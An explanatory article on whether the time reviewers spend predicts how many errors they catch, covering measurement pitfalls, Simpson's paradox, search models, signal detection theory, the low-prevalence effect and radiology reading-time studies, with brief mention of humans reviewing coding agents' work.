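# Does time spent reviewing predict catching errors?

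## What would it mean for review time to predict catching errors?

In many lines of work, a second person checks something before anyone relies on it. Pharmacists check prescriptions, programmers read one another's code, and auditors check companies' accounts. More recently, people have begun reviewing the work of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. Review is meant to catch errors, but it is hard to measure what share of them a reviewer catches, because nobody has a list of the ones that were missed. Time is easier to measure, since almost any computer system can record how long a reviewer had an item open. So employers and regulators often judge reviewers by how long they spend, and some rules set a minimum time.

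Judging reviewers by the time they spend makes sense only if time is connected with catching errors. Time may predict detection, meaning that reviewers caught a larger share of the errors in the longer reviews on record. Or it may cause detection, meaning that the same reviewer would catch more errors in the same item if someone made her take longer. People easily confuse these two claims, which need different evidence.

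For some purposes, it is enough that review time predicts catching errors, whatever the reason. If short reviews tend to miss more errors, a manager who can repeat only a tenth of last month's reviews can use review time to help choose which ones. But locking the "approve" button for two minutes helps only if the extra time itself leads reviewers to find more errors.

### Counting what a reviewer catches

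*Review time* is the time a reviewer spends on one item before deciding about it. *Attended time* is the part of review time the reviewer spends examining the item, rather than answering a message or staring past the screen. An *enforced minimum time* is a rule, timer or locked button that stops a reviewer from deciding before a set time has passed. It can guarantee review time but not attended time.

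Describing how well a reviewer does takes more than one number. Suppose a reviewer goes through 1,000 items, of which 20 contain an error:

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item contains an error | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Item is sound | 50 | 930 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The *detection rate*, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, here 14 of 20, or 70 per cent. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that she wrongly flags, 50 of 980, or about 5 per cent. *Prevalence* is the share of items that contain an error, 20 of 1,000, or 2 per cent.

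When errors are this rare, the share of correct decisions is a nearly worthless measure. The reviewer in the table gets 944 of 1,000 decisions right, while someone who passed every item unread would get 980 right. The detection rate is also flawed, because a reviewer can raise it to 100 per cent by flagging everything. If reviewers who take longer simply become more suspicious, they will catch more errors and raise more false alarms without getting any better at telling good items from bad. Evidence that time helps must therefore include both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

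Low prevalence also makes the detection rate hard to estimate. If the reviewer catches 14 of 20 errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent. A researcher would need roughly 290 errors in each of two groups to show, by the usual statistical standards, that longer review had raised detection from 70 to 80 per cent. At 2 per cent prevalence, that means about 14,500 items per group. Experimenters avoid this problem by using *seeded errors*, which they insert deliberately so that they know whether the reviewer caught them.

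### How the records can mislead

Suppose the reviewer in the table inspects each of the 1,000 items for exactly four minutes, and spends another five minutes writing up each item she flags, rightly or wrongly. Her log then contains 64 reviews of nine minutes and 936 of four. The 14 errors she caught are all in nine-minute reviews and the 6 she missed are all in four-minute reviews, so among the items with errors, review time predicts detection perfectly. But because she inspected every item for the same time, differences in inspection time cannot explain why she caught some errors and missed others.

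Now a manager reads the log and locks the "approve" button until nine minutes have passed. The whole job now takes 150 hours instead of 72. If the six missed errors all break a regulation that the reviewer has never heard of, the extra 78 hours won't help her catch them. If they are all on a last page that she would have reached in the fifth minute, she may catch every one. The log is the same in both cases, so the manager had no way of knowing which it was.

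In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a seeded defect. Tasks in which people recognised a hidden defect lasted 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for those in which they missed it. But these times ran until the participant handed the work over, so they also included time spent on fixing.

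How much this matters depends on what one compares. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, writes the time a person needs to make use of an AI's draft as

P + L + V + q · s(V) · R

where P and L are the minutes spent on instructing the AI and waiting for it, V the minutes of checking, q the chance that the draft is defective, s(V) the chance that V minutes of checking will reveal the defect, and R the minutes of repair. Repair costs time only when the checker finds something. For the reviewer in the table the last term is 0.02 × 0.7 × 5, or 0.07 minutes, which is about four seconds per item when spread over all 1,000. Her false alarms, which Lijo's model leaves out, bring it to about nineteen seconds. So the distortion is severe for anyone who compares single reviews with one another, and slight for anyone who compares one reviewer's monthly average with another's when nearly all the items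 are sound. Laboratory studies, in which a third or a half of the items may contain an error, are more exposed than everyday records.

A researcher can also stop timing once the reviewer identifies an error. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) timed each error from when a reviewer opened the code change until she wrote a comment that correctly identified it. This gives a well-defined time for every error caught, but none for errors missed.

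Difficulty has the opposite effect, because reviewers spend longer on hard errors and still miss more of them. Suppose that reviewers give easy errors two or four minutes, and catch 85 per cent of them in two minutes and 95 per cent in four. They give hard errors six or eight minutes, and catch 35 per cent in six and 45 per cent in eight. Two more minutes raise the detection rate by ten percentage points for either kind. But if the records are pooled, with equal numbers of reviews at each length, the detection rate is 90 per cent for the short reviews and 40 per cent for the long ones, which makes longer reviews look less effective.

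Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) cites a simulation in which 1.67 per cent of randomly generated tables showed a full reversal. Reversals are probably more common in review records, because reviewers tend to look longer at items that give them trouble. Research on tests shows a similar pattern. *The Skilled, the Knowledgeable, and the Motivated* reports that students in a large computer-based reading assessment took longer over harder tasks, and according to *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect*, wrong answers generally take longer than right ones.

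Differences in skill can also hide a benefit of taking more time, because experts may need less of it. In *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and Ilgen, 2015), experienced emergency physicians judged written cases more quickly and more accurately than residents, who were still in training. This doesn't mean the residents would have done better by going faster. Experts aren't always faster, either. In the reading assessment, the better readers spent more time on the tasks. *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information* (Engelhardt and Goldhammer, 2019) offers a possible explanation for these differing results. Practice makes parts of a task automatic, so an able person who answers an easy question fast is usually right. A weaker person facing a hard question has to work through it step by step, and a fast answer often means that they gave up or skipped something.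 The link between speed and success across a group can therefore be positive, negative or zero, depending on who took the test and how hard it was.

Temperament also matters, because some people want more evidence than others before they commit themselves, and they tend to be slower and more often right. *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* reports an experiment in which people who took longer over quick judgements, about two seconds each, were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.57. Whether a correlation like that misleads depends on how careful reviewers use their time. If they catch more errors simply because they look longer, a hurried colleague could catch as many by looking as long. But if they catch more because they compare the work with the specification line by line, the extra time is a by-product of that comparison,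 and a colleague who spends as long without opening the specification gains nothing.

Skill and caution can also cancel each other out. In *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs*, Hedge, Powell and colleagues (2018) collected 114 correlations between how much a harder version of a task slowed people down and how many extra errors it led them to make. The average correlation was 0.17, and the range was −0.45 to 0.78. They explain this with models in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then answers. People who gather evidence inefficiently are slow and make more errors, while people with a high threshold are slow and make fewer. In a group that contains both, the correlation can take almost any value. The tasks were quick laboratory choices, and the correlations concern differences between two conditions rather than raw times,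 so the 0.17 figure does not carry over to professional review. The mechanism may well carry over, so a zero correlation in review records is poor evidence that time makes no difference.

### Three kinds of comparison

The most common evidence is a comparison of average review time and detection rate across reviewers. An employer can use this to decide whose work to sample more heavily, but not to predict whether a fast reviewer would catch more errors by slowing down, because fast and slow reviewers also differ in skill, in caution and often in the items they receive.

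Comparing a reviewer's slow reviews with the same reviewer's fast ones removes the effect of whatever is stable about the person, and can give a completely different answer. Kievit and colleagues point out that people who are faster on mental tasks are generally also more accurate, while any one person who speeds up generally becomes less accurate. They compare this with alcohol and intelligence. People with higher childhood IQs drink more in later life, but no one thinks that drinking raised their scores. The gaze recordings of Dissanayake and colleagues show a similar reversal. When all tasks were pooled, people's eyes came to rest fewer times per minute when they resolved a hidden defect than when they did not. Among the 16 participants who resolved one such defect and failed on another, their eyes came to rest more often when they succeeded.

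Comparing a reviewer only with herself still leaves other influences on the link between review time and errors caught. Her items differ in difficulty, writing up an error adds minutes, and she herself varies from day to day. Ruling out these influences requires assigning her review time at random, so that neither the item's difficulty nor the discovery of an error can affect the time she is given. Kievit and colleagues consider this kind of intervention, preferably with the same person in both conditions, the strongest way to find out what happens within individuals.

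Research on medical diagnosis shows that time spent can predict accuracy when researchers only observe it but not when they assign it. Sherbino, Dore and Wood (2012), in *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, found in a simulation that doctors' faster diagnoses were more accurate, even after allowing for how much each doctor knew. In a controlled trial, Norman, Sherbino and Dore (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, told some residents to be careful, thorough and reflective and others to answer as quickly as possible. The careful group took 30 per cent longer over each case and was no more accurate. In the experiment by Monteiro and colleagues, doctors took 55 seconds per case when told to be fast and 73 when told to be slow, with no difference in accuracy. Since these instructions did not affect accuracy, the most likely explanation for the earlier correlation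 is that doctors answer quickly when a case is clear to them.

Extra time may still help in other tasks. The doctors worked from short written cases that gave them all the information, and in the experiment with known times the slow group had only 18 seconds more. Searching a long document without knowing whether it contains an error is a different task. Engelhardt and Goldhammer hold that when an experimenter makes one person work at several speeds, accuracy always falls as speed rises. That can be true alongside the doctors' results if even the hurried doctors had enough time, since each further second tends to help less.

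What the experimenter assigns also matters. Telling reviewers to be thorough means asking them to work more carefully as well as for longer, so if Norman's residents had done better, nobody could have known whether the care or the time had helped. A deadline takes time away, and a locked button adds time that the reviewer may not use. Results from one of these methods can't be applied to the others without further argument. The researcher also has to compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, because regrouping participants by the time they actually took lets difficulty and temperament affect the comparison again.

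### Measuring the time

Recorded review time is often a poor measure of how long anyone spent reviewing. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), a paper on code review at Meta, reports that most research on the subject uses the wall-clock time from when a programmer publishes a change until someone merges or abandons it. That span can include nights, weekends and days when nobody opened the change. Meta counts only the time a change is under review or waiting for review, and separately records how long engineers spend viewing it.

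Viewing time is also an imperfect measure, because a screen can stay open after the reviewer leaves. The usual remedy is to stop counting after a set period without clicks or keystrokes, but the result then depends on the length of that period. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* found 58 articles that measured active use, only 34 of which explained what counted as active or cited a source that did. The software company Epic sets its limit at 5 seconds of inactivity. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* found that its estimates barely changed with limits from 5 to 10 minutes, but even the shortest of these is 60 times as long as Epic's.

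A short limit on idle time excludes time spent reading and thinking. In the coding-agent experiment of Dissanayake and colleagues, participants went without typing for 62 per cent of the time on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect, and for 43 per cent where they did not. Software that counted time without typing as absence would have removed a larger share of the time from successful reviews than from failed ones. A long limit can count breaks as review time.

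Interruptions are easier to subtract from review time if people record them. The software teams in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) logged the start, end and interrupted minutes of each work session, and the analysts subtracted the interrupted minutes. The remaining time still included repairing defects and validating fixes, so it didn't measure review alone. Subtraction also leaves in any time that an interruption adds after it ends. In *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), reviewers who had broken off started again from the beginning in a third of cases and reread all the code. They were paying attention while they reread, but some of that time went to code they had already reviewed. The effect was small in the emergency physicians' experiment, where interruptions added about 8 seconds to a case and *Disrupting Diagnostic Reasoning* reports no change in accuracy.

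If idle minutes fall at random, they make time look less important than it is. The slope that a researcher estimates between recorded time and detection shrinks by the factor

variance of attended time ÷ (variance of attended time + variance of idle time)

If attended time has a standard deviation of two minutes and idle time has one of four, attended time accounts for 4 ÷ (4 + 16), or a fifth, of the variance in recorded time, so the researcher sees a fifth of the real effect. This assumes that idle minutes fall at random, which they may not. If tired reviewers both let their attention wander and overlook errors, longer recorded times will be associated with more misses, and reviewing slowly will appear harmful.

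### Errors nobody reported

The other half of the comparison, the detection rate, requires a count of all the errors present, including those that everyone missed. That count seldom exists outside experiments, so people count only the errors that were caught or came to light later. Suppose a slow reviewer catches 14 of 20 errors and a fast one catches 11 of 20, and a third of the errors each missed later surface through complaints. The slow reviewer appears to have caught 14 of 16 (88 per cent) and the fast one 11 of 14 (79 per cent). Both rates are too high, and the gap between them is 9 points instead of the real 15.

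Hospitals have this problem with medication errors. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* notes that a reporting system relies on people being aware of their own errors. The standard method is to have an observer follow the nurse, write down each dose and compare the notes with the prescription. According to *Medication-related adverse events in health care*, direct surveillance and computerised methods have detected up to eight times as many harmful events as voluntary reports.

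When no one can watch the work, an independent audit of the finished items can supply the missing count. Lijo asks for auditors who do not know which group an item came from and who check both groups in the same way. If auditors miss the same share of errors in both groups, they will understate any difference between the groups but will not create a false one. They can create a false difference if they are better at spotting one kind of error than another.

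Seeded errors avoid the problem of the missing count because the experimenter knows where each one is. But they may be easier to find than natural errors, and Lijo warns that they can overstate detection. They also vary widely in how hard they are to resolve. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved the hidden defect 8 per cent of the time in one programming task and 75 per cent of the time in another. The researchers had not seen this difference when they piloted the tasks.

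## How does the chance of spotting an error grow with the time spent looking?

Suppose an experimenter has seeded an item with one error and a reviewer is looking for it. The simplest model of her search makes two assumptions. However long she looks, she can recognise only some errors, a share *a* of them. And as long as a recognisable error remains unfound, her chance of finding it in the next second stays the same, at about 1 in τ, where τ (the Greek letter tau) is the average number of seconds she needs to find one. The chance that she still hasn't found it after t seconds is then e^(−t/τ), by the same arithmetic as radioactive decay, and her detection rate is

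P(t) = a(1 − e^(−t/τ))

If a is 0.8 and τ is 30 seconds, the detection rate grows like this:

| Seconds spent looking | Detection rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 23 |
| 30 | 51 |
| 60 | 69 |
| 120 | 79 |

The first minute raises the detection rate by 69 percentage points and the second by about 9. Any further time can add only a point or two, because the detection rate can't exceed a however long she looks. To catch the remaining fifth of the errors, her employer would need to train her, give her better tools or ask someone else.

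In the formula, t is the time the reviewer spends paying attention to the item. If a timer locks the "approve" button for 60 seconds and she examines the item for only 10 of them, her detection rate is 23 per cent, the same as if she had approved it after 10 seconds. The log will record 60 seconds, and anyone who uses that figure in the formula will expect 69 per cent. Making sure she faces the screen would not solve this, because people can look without paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rarer targets.

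The curve flattens because the reviewer in the model searches at random and may check the same place twice. Someone who reads a contract once, straight through at a steady pace, finds errors at a steady rate until the end. If a deadline stops her early, she misses any errors on the unread pages.

The curve's shape also changes if some errors are harder to find than others. If half of the recognisable errors have a τ of 10 seconds and the other half a τ of 90, the detection rate is 59 per cent after one minute and 69 per cent after two. Going from two minutes to four adds almost 8 points, compared with less than 2 on the original curve. Using a curve like this to set a sensible minimum review time therefore requires first estimating how long the errors that matter take to find.

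### Which misses more time can mend

A reviewer may miss an error by chance and catch it on another try, or may miss it every time. Researchers call the first kind of miss stochastic and the second deterministic, and they can tell them apart by showing people the same items twice. On the curve above, a reviewer who looks for one minute misses 31 per cent of errors. If all her misses were due to chance, about 10 per cent of the errors would remain uncaught after a second, separate one-minute look. If she could never catch a fifth of the errors, 21 per cent would remain.

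*Errors in visual search: Are they stochastic or deterministic?* (2024) found that misses may be almost entirely random when targets are clearly visible, and suggests that little except more time and attention would reduce them. People missed faint targets more consistently, and drawing attention to those targets helped to some extent. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, likewise trace consistent misses to the target. A reviewer who overlooks an error of that sort is likely to overlook it again on a second look.

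Radiologists' eye movements give a more detailed picture of how people miss things. Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, which are small round growths. As *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes, they sorted the misses by how long the radiologist's gaze had rested near the nodule:

- In a search error, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. This accounted for about 30 per cent of errors.
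- In a recognition error, she looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds and did not pick it out from the background. This accounted for about 25 per cent.
- In a decision error, she looked at it for longer than that, and Kundel and Nodine inferred that she had noticed it and wrongly dismissed it. This accounted for the remaining 45 per cent.

A programmer checking code can fail in the same ways. She may never open the faulty file, may read the faulty line without noticing the error, or may notice the error and decide it is harmless.

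More time can fix search errors if the reviewer spends it on parts she hasn't examined. It may fix a recognition error if she returns to the same spot. It is least likely to fix a decision error, since she has already considered the evidence and has nothing new to judge it by. If radiologists missed 30 of 100 nodules, with the three types of error in the proportions that Kundel and Nodine found, fixing every search error would raise the detection rate from 70 to 79 per cent. Fixing every recognition error as well would raise it to about 86. Catching the rest would require better judgement or more information, such as an earlier scan of the same patient.

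These proportions vary widely between tasks. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation*, decision errors are the most common kind in chest X-rays but made up a fairly small share in a study of CT scans, which show the lung in slices. When radiologists viewed a simulated flight through the colon, they made almost no search errors, and most of their misses were failures to recognise something they had looked at. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* reports that radiologists rarely missed a nodule without looking at it, and concludes that incomplete search did not cause the misses. But *Errors in visual search: How can we reduce them?* (2025) calls decision errors "vanishingly rare" in simple laboratory searches, such as finding a letter T. Laboratory searches may therefore make extra time look more useful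 than it is in work that depends on judgement.

*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* tested whether showing people where they had looked helped them find rare targets, as it should if they missed things mainly because they had not looked in the right place. The feedback seemed to help in the first of four experiments but not in the other three, and in some cases it made their performance worse.

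Experts also learn a lot before they have searched at all. Taylor Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, in *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, cite evidence that experts can sometimes tell within 250 milliseconds whether an image contains something abnormal. This first impression, known as gist, then directs them to the most important areas. The model can allow for it by starting the curve at g, the share of errors that the reviewer catches at first glance:

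P(t) = g + (a − g)(1 − e^(−t/τ))

If g is 0.3, the detection rate is 44 per cent after 10 seconds and 73 per cent after 60. The extra 50 seconds add 29 percentage points, compared with 46 for a reviewer who learns nothing from the first glance. This may be why a skilled radiologist can read faster without missing much more. This reasoning probably applies less well to text. A lawyer may see at a glance that a contract is badly drafted, but she has to read page nine to find a wrong figure there.

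### Seeing better or suspecting more

When a reviewer catches more errors, signal detection theory can help tell whether she has become better at recognising them or only more suspicious. The theory assumes that each item she examines leaves her with a degree of suspicion that can be written as a number. For sound items, these numbers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For items with errors, they follow a bell curve of the same width with a higher average. The curves overlap because some sound items look odd and some errors look correct. The distance between the two averages, called d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well she can tell errors from sound work.

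The reviewer also needs a *decision threshold*, c, the level of suspicion above which she flags an item. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

detection rate = Φ(d′ − c)
false alarm rate = Φ(−c)

Lowering c increases both. The reviewer described earlier, who caught 14 of 20 errors and flagged 50 of 980 sound items, has a d′ of about 2.16 and a threshold of about 1.64. She could come to catch 17 errors in two quite different ways:

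| | d′ | Threshold | Errors caught (of 20) | Sound items flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.16 | 1.64 | 14 | 50 |
| She becomes more suspicious | 2.16 | 1.20 | 17 | 113 |
| She tells errors apart better | 2.60 | 1.64 | 17 | 50 |

A longer look could have either effect. If the reviewer uses the time to compare an item with its specification, d′ should rise. But if she has already found nothing wrong and a timer keeps her on the page, she may doubt things she would otherwise have passed, or feel that she should find something to justify the wait. Her threshold then falls, and she catches three more errors but also raises 63 more false alarms.

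False alarms can also rise when the reviewer's threshold stays the same. A long document contains many details that might look wrong, and each one she examines is another chance to object by mistake. If she wrongly objects to one sound detail in 200, she will flag about 5 per cent of sound documents after examining 10 details in each, and 14 per cent after examining 30.

### Why people miss rare errors

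In an experiment published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists studies that have found this "prevalence effect" in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of cancer in mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that it also affects trained radiologists and American airport screeners.

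Errors can be far rarer in practice than in laboratory studies. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, breast screening in North America finds cancer in three or four of every 1,000 women. Specific types of error can be even rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting the items that appeared least often.

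One reason is that people stop looking sooner. A searcher who has found nothing eventually gives up, at a point researchers call her *quitting threshold*. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes a model by Chun and Wolfe as the most thorough account of how people stop. In this model, a quick first pass over the whole scene ranks each object, partly by how much it resembles the target. The searcher then inspects the objects one at a time, starting with the most promising, and gives up when the rest seem too unlikely to be worth inspecting. After a long run of scenes without a target, she gives up earlier. If a timer then makes her continue, she spends the extra seconds on the objects she considered least promising. These may include an error that looks nothing like what she expects, but they also include many correct details.

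Stopping early is reasonable when errors are rare. Suppose the reviewer in the first search model has looked for a minute and found nothing. If half of all items contain an error, the chance that she will find one in the next ten seconds is about 1 in 43. If one item in 50 contains an error, the chance is about 1 in 1,600. If she has learned from experience that errors are this rare, a manager who wants her to keep looking is asking her to ignore that experience.

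Early stopping explains only part of the effect. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) describes a simulated baggage search in which 98 per cent of images contained a target. People became much slower to answer "absent" and raised more false alarms. Their "present" answers did not get faster, although they should have if people simply speed up whichever answer they give most often.

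In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert varied target prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 images. As targets became rarer, people answered "absent" sooner and demanded more evidence before answering "present". Their d′ and the time they took to report a target did not change.

Wolfe and Van Wert explain these results with the model now called the multiple-decision model. The searcher compares each object she attends to with a decision threshold, and continues until she finds a target or reaches her quitting threshold. Low prevalence changes both thresholds, so she examines fewer objects and needs stronger evidence to call any of them a target. (Taylor Phillips and colleagues use the same model to interpret how English radiologists' readings change over a long session.) An enforced minimum time can counter early quitting if the reviewer spends it searching. It doesn't reduce the evidence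 she needs, so she may come across the error in the extra time and still dismiss it.

### What happened when experimenters slowed searchers down

In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and five colleagues gave people searching for rare targets "speeding tickets", penalties for answering too quickly. People slowed down but still missed many of the targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the group tried seven remedies, including this one and having two people search together. The only remedy that improved the detection of rare targets was to insert short bursts of trials in which targets were common and tell people after each answer whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms.

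The failure of the speeding tickets is weaker evidence against slowing people down than it first appears. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suggest several reasons why the extra time may not have helped. People had to keep track of their own speed while they searched. They may have learned to wait before starting to search, which would satisfy the rule without adding any time spent looking. Or the slowdown may have been too small to overcome the habit of answering "absent". A locked button would spare people from tracking their speed, but they could still wait before starting to search.

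Fleck and Mitroff's own experiment points to a different cause of fast misses. They had 20 young adults look for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among 3 to 18 pictures of toys, clothes, birds, fruit and other objects. Each person completed 1,400 trials in three blocks, with a tool present in 50, 10 or 2 per cent of the trials. They could take as long as they liked, and nobody told them whether they were right. Half could reverse an answer by pressing a key during the next trial.

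| | Tool in 50% of trials | Tool in 10% | Tool in 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, no chance to correct | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Missed, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Missed, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Corrections removed more than half of the misses for the rarest tools. Of all corrections, 94 per cent reversed a miss, and false alarms stayed below 1 per cent in every block. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. The timing fits this explanation. In the group that could not correct its answers, people responded 161 milliseconds more slowly just after missing a rare tool than just before, although nobody had told them about the mistake.

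Without the corrections, the data would look like evidence that people applied a stricter threshold for reporting a tool when tools were rarer. In the group that could not correct its answers, false alarms fell from 0.70 per cent when tools were common to 0.06 per cent when they were rarest. These averages give a d′ of about 3.7 in all three blocks and a threshold that rises from about 2.5 to 3.2, though these figures are rough because the false alarm rates rest on only a handful of mistakes. But someone who had examined a hammer and decided that it was not a tool would have no reason to change her answer a second later, so at least some of the apparent caution in such data may be due to slips of the hand.

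Fleck and Mitroff say that prevalence has no effect once people can correct themselves, but their study, with 10 people per group, was too small to establish this. After corrections, people missed 10 per cent of the rare tools and 4 per cent of the common ones, a difference that was not statistically significant but could well be real. In other laboratory searches, letting people correct themselves has reduced the prevalence effect but not eliminated it.

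How far the finding applies to a job depends on how quickly people do it. Participants took less than three seconds per trial on average. Fleck and Mitroff say airport screeners usually spend three to five seconds on a bag, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and they think rapid responding is unlikely to explain radiologists' misses. Where people do answer by reflex, an option to undo the last decision lets them correct slips with almost no delay. A compulsory wait before every decision might also prevent slips, but it would equally delay the items the reviewer would have judged correctly anyway.

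Some newer experiments improved people's searches by changing what they expected or what they had to answer. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the experimenters scattered trials with known targets among the ordinary ones and gave people feedback on those trials. People then searched for longer and found more of the rare targets. They could have stopped earlier, so they presumably spent the extra time looking.

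*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* instead asked people to pick out whichever object most resembled the target, whether or not a target was there. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, this greatly reduced the prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people asked whether one is present can answer "no" after a cursory look and nearly always be right. Picking the closest match requires comparing the objects every time. A reviewer could similarly name the most doubtful passage in each item before passing it, although searching for pictures on a screen is very different from reading a contract or a page of code.

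## Do radiologists who read faster miss more?

Radiologists search images for rare and often faint abnormalities, and hospital computers record when they open each scan and when they sign the report. Radiology is therefore a good place to test whether people at work follow the curve that describes laboratory searches. (Radiologists "read" scans, so reading time here means review time.) The studies disagree, mainly because they compare different things. In one experiment, radiologists had to read at two speeds. Other researchers compared long readings with short ones, the start of a session with its end, or scans that radiologists got wrong with scans they got right.

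### Reading at double speed

In an experiment published in 2015, researchers established how long each of five radiologists normally took to report a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at that speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. The researchers assigned the scans at random. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 scans at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at double speed.

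Because the researchers set the pace, the experiment is the most direct evidence that hurrying radiologists makes them miss more. But it was a pilot with only five radiologists. If each of the 120 readings is treated as independent, the increase in major misses could plausibly be from 3 to 30 percentage points. That range is too narrow, because the same five people did all the readings. Four of them did worse at double speed and one did better. If speed made no difference, at least four of the five would still do worse about 19 per cent of the time.

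The experiment also tested only the effect of speeding radiologists up. If their detection levels off with time, as the search curve does, those who miss more when rushed may gain little from slowing down.

Experiments with chest X-rays have had similar results. Radiologists miss more cancers when they see an image for a second or less than when they see it for at least four seconds, but in some experiments they did about as well in four seconds as with unlimited time. They nearly always notice an obvious cancer, even in a quarter of a second, and sometimes miss a subtle one however long they look. The four-second figure doesn't apply to CT scans, which may contain hundreds of images.

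### Longer readings and more false alarms

A much larger study measured reading time without trying to change it. Carney, Bogart and colleagues (2012), in *Association Between Time Spent Interpreting, Level of Confidence and Accuracy*, gave 119 American radiologists a test set of 109 mammograms (breast X-rays). Depending on the set, 15 or 30 of the women had cancer. For each woman, the radiologists marked the most significant abnormality, decided whether to recall her for further tests, and rated their confidence in that decision.

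Among the women with cancer, each extra minute of viewing went with a 1.12-fold higher chance that the radiologist recalled them. Among the healthy women it went with a larger increase in false alarms, which depended on how confident the radiologist was:

| Radiologist's confidence | False alarms, compared with neutral readings | Change in false alarms per extra minute |
|---|---|---|
| Very confident | × 0.55 | × 1.42 |
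| Confident | × 0.68 | × 1.40 |
| Neutral | × 1 | × 1.38 |
| Not confident | × 1.41 | × 1.20 |

If neutral readings wrongly flag 10 per cent of healthy women, an extra minute goes with about 3.8 more false alarms per 100 women in neutral readings and about 2.3 more in very confident ones. The increase is smaller in very confident readings because radiologists raised few false alarms in them to begin with, although relative to that low starting rate, extra time appears to do the most harm there.

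Suppose that radiologists catch 70 per cent of cancers and wrongly flag 10 per cent of healthy women, and that an extra minute actually multiplies these rates by 1.12 and 1.38. In a group of 1,000 women, 5 of whom have cancer, the radiologists would spend almost 17 more hours, catch 0.4 more cancers and raise 38 more false alarms. Their d′, which measures how well they tell cancer from healthy tissue, would barely rise, from 1.81 to 1.88. Their decision threshold would fall from 1.28 to 1.09, so they would mostly have become more ready to suspect cancer. If they caught 80 per cent of cancers to begin with, d′ would rise more, from 2.12 to 2.35, so the same ratios could also reflect some real improvement.

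However, the extra time may not have caused any of this, because radiologists can take longer when they see a suspicious shadow, whether or not it is cancer. The data fit this explanation, since radiologists spent longer on the women they recalled than on those they didn't, both among healthy women and among women with cancer. Carney and colleagues write that longer viewing "resulted in" slightly higher sensitivity, but their study design can't establish that the extra time was the cause. They suggest that a radiologist who is unsure might do better to ask a colleague than to keep looking.

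The study's reading times also included interruptions. The radiologists took the test on their own, many of them at home, and the software had no pause button. If someone left to answer the door, the time away counted towards the mammogram on her screen. Carney and colleagues therefore dropped all 1,443 readings longer than five minutes, 11 per cent of the total. They chose this limit after watching seven radiologists read 320 cases without interruption, when more than 98 per cent of the readings took less than five minutes, so most of the dropped readings were probably interrupted. But the rule also removed any uninterrupted readings that took more than five minutes, and it kept readings with short interruptions, such as a 90-second reading interrupted by a two-minute phone call.

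### Speeding up during a session

Breast screening provides far more data because radiologists read mammograms in long batches. Researchers can track how the radiologists' accuracy changes as they gradually speed up.

Taylor Phillips and colleagues followed 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. At the start of a session, the experts took an average of 73.7 seconds per woman and recalled 4.66 per cent of women for further tests. By the time they had reached the 200th woman without a break of at least 20 minutes, they took 55.1 seconds and recalled 3.24 per cent. The share of cancers they caught did not change significantly.

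Unlike most studies of review, this one has a reasonable count of the errors that everyone missed. Screening found cancer in 8,761 women, and another 2,046 were diagnosed after developing symptoms within three years of screening. Some of those 2,046 cancers may have been invisible or not yet present when the women were screened.

In one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read the same women's images in opposite orders. Both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went along, so differences between the women at the start and end of a session can't explain the change. Differences between experts who preferred long sessions and those who preferred short ones can't explain it either, because the pattern was the same when the researchers compared only sessions of at least a given length.

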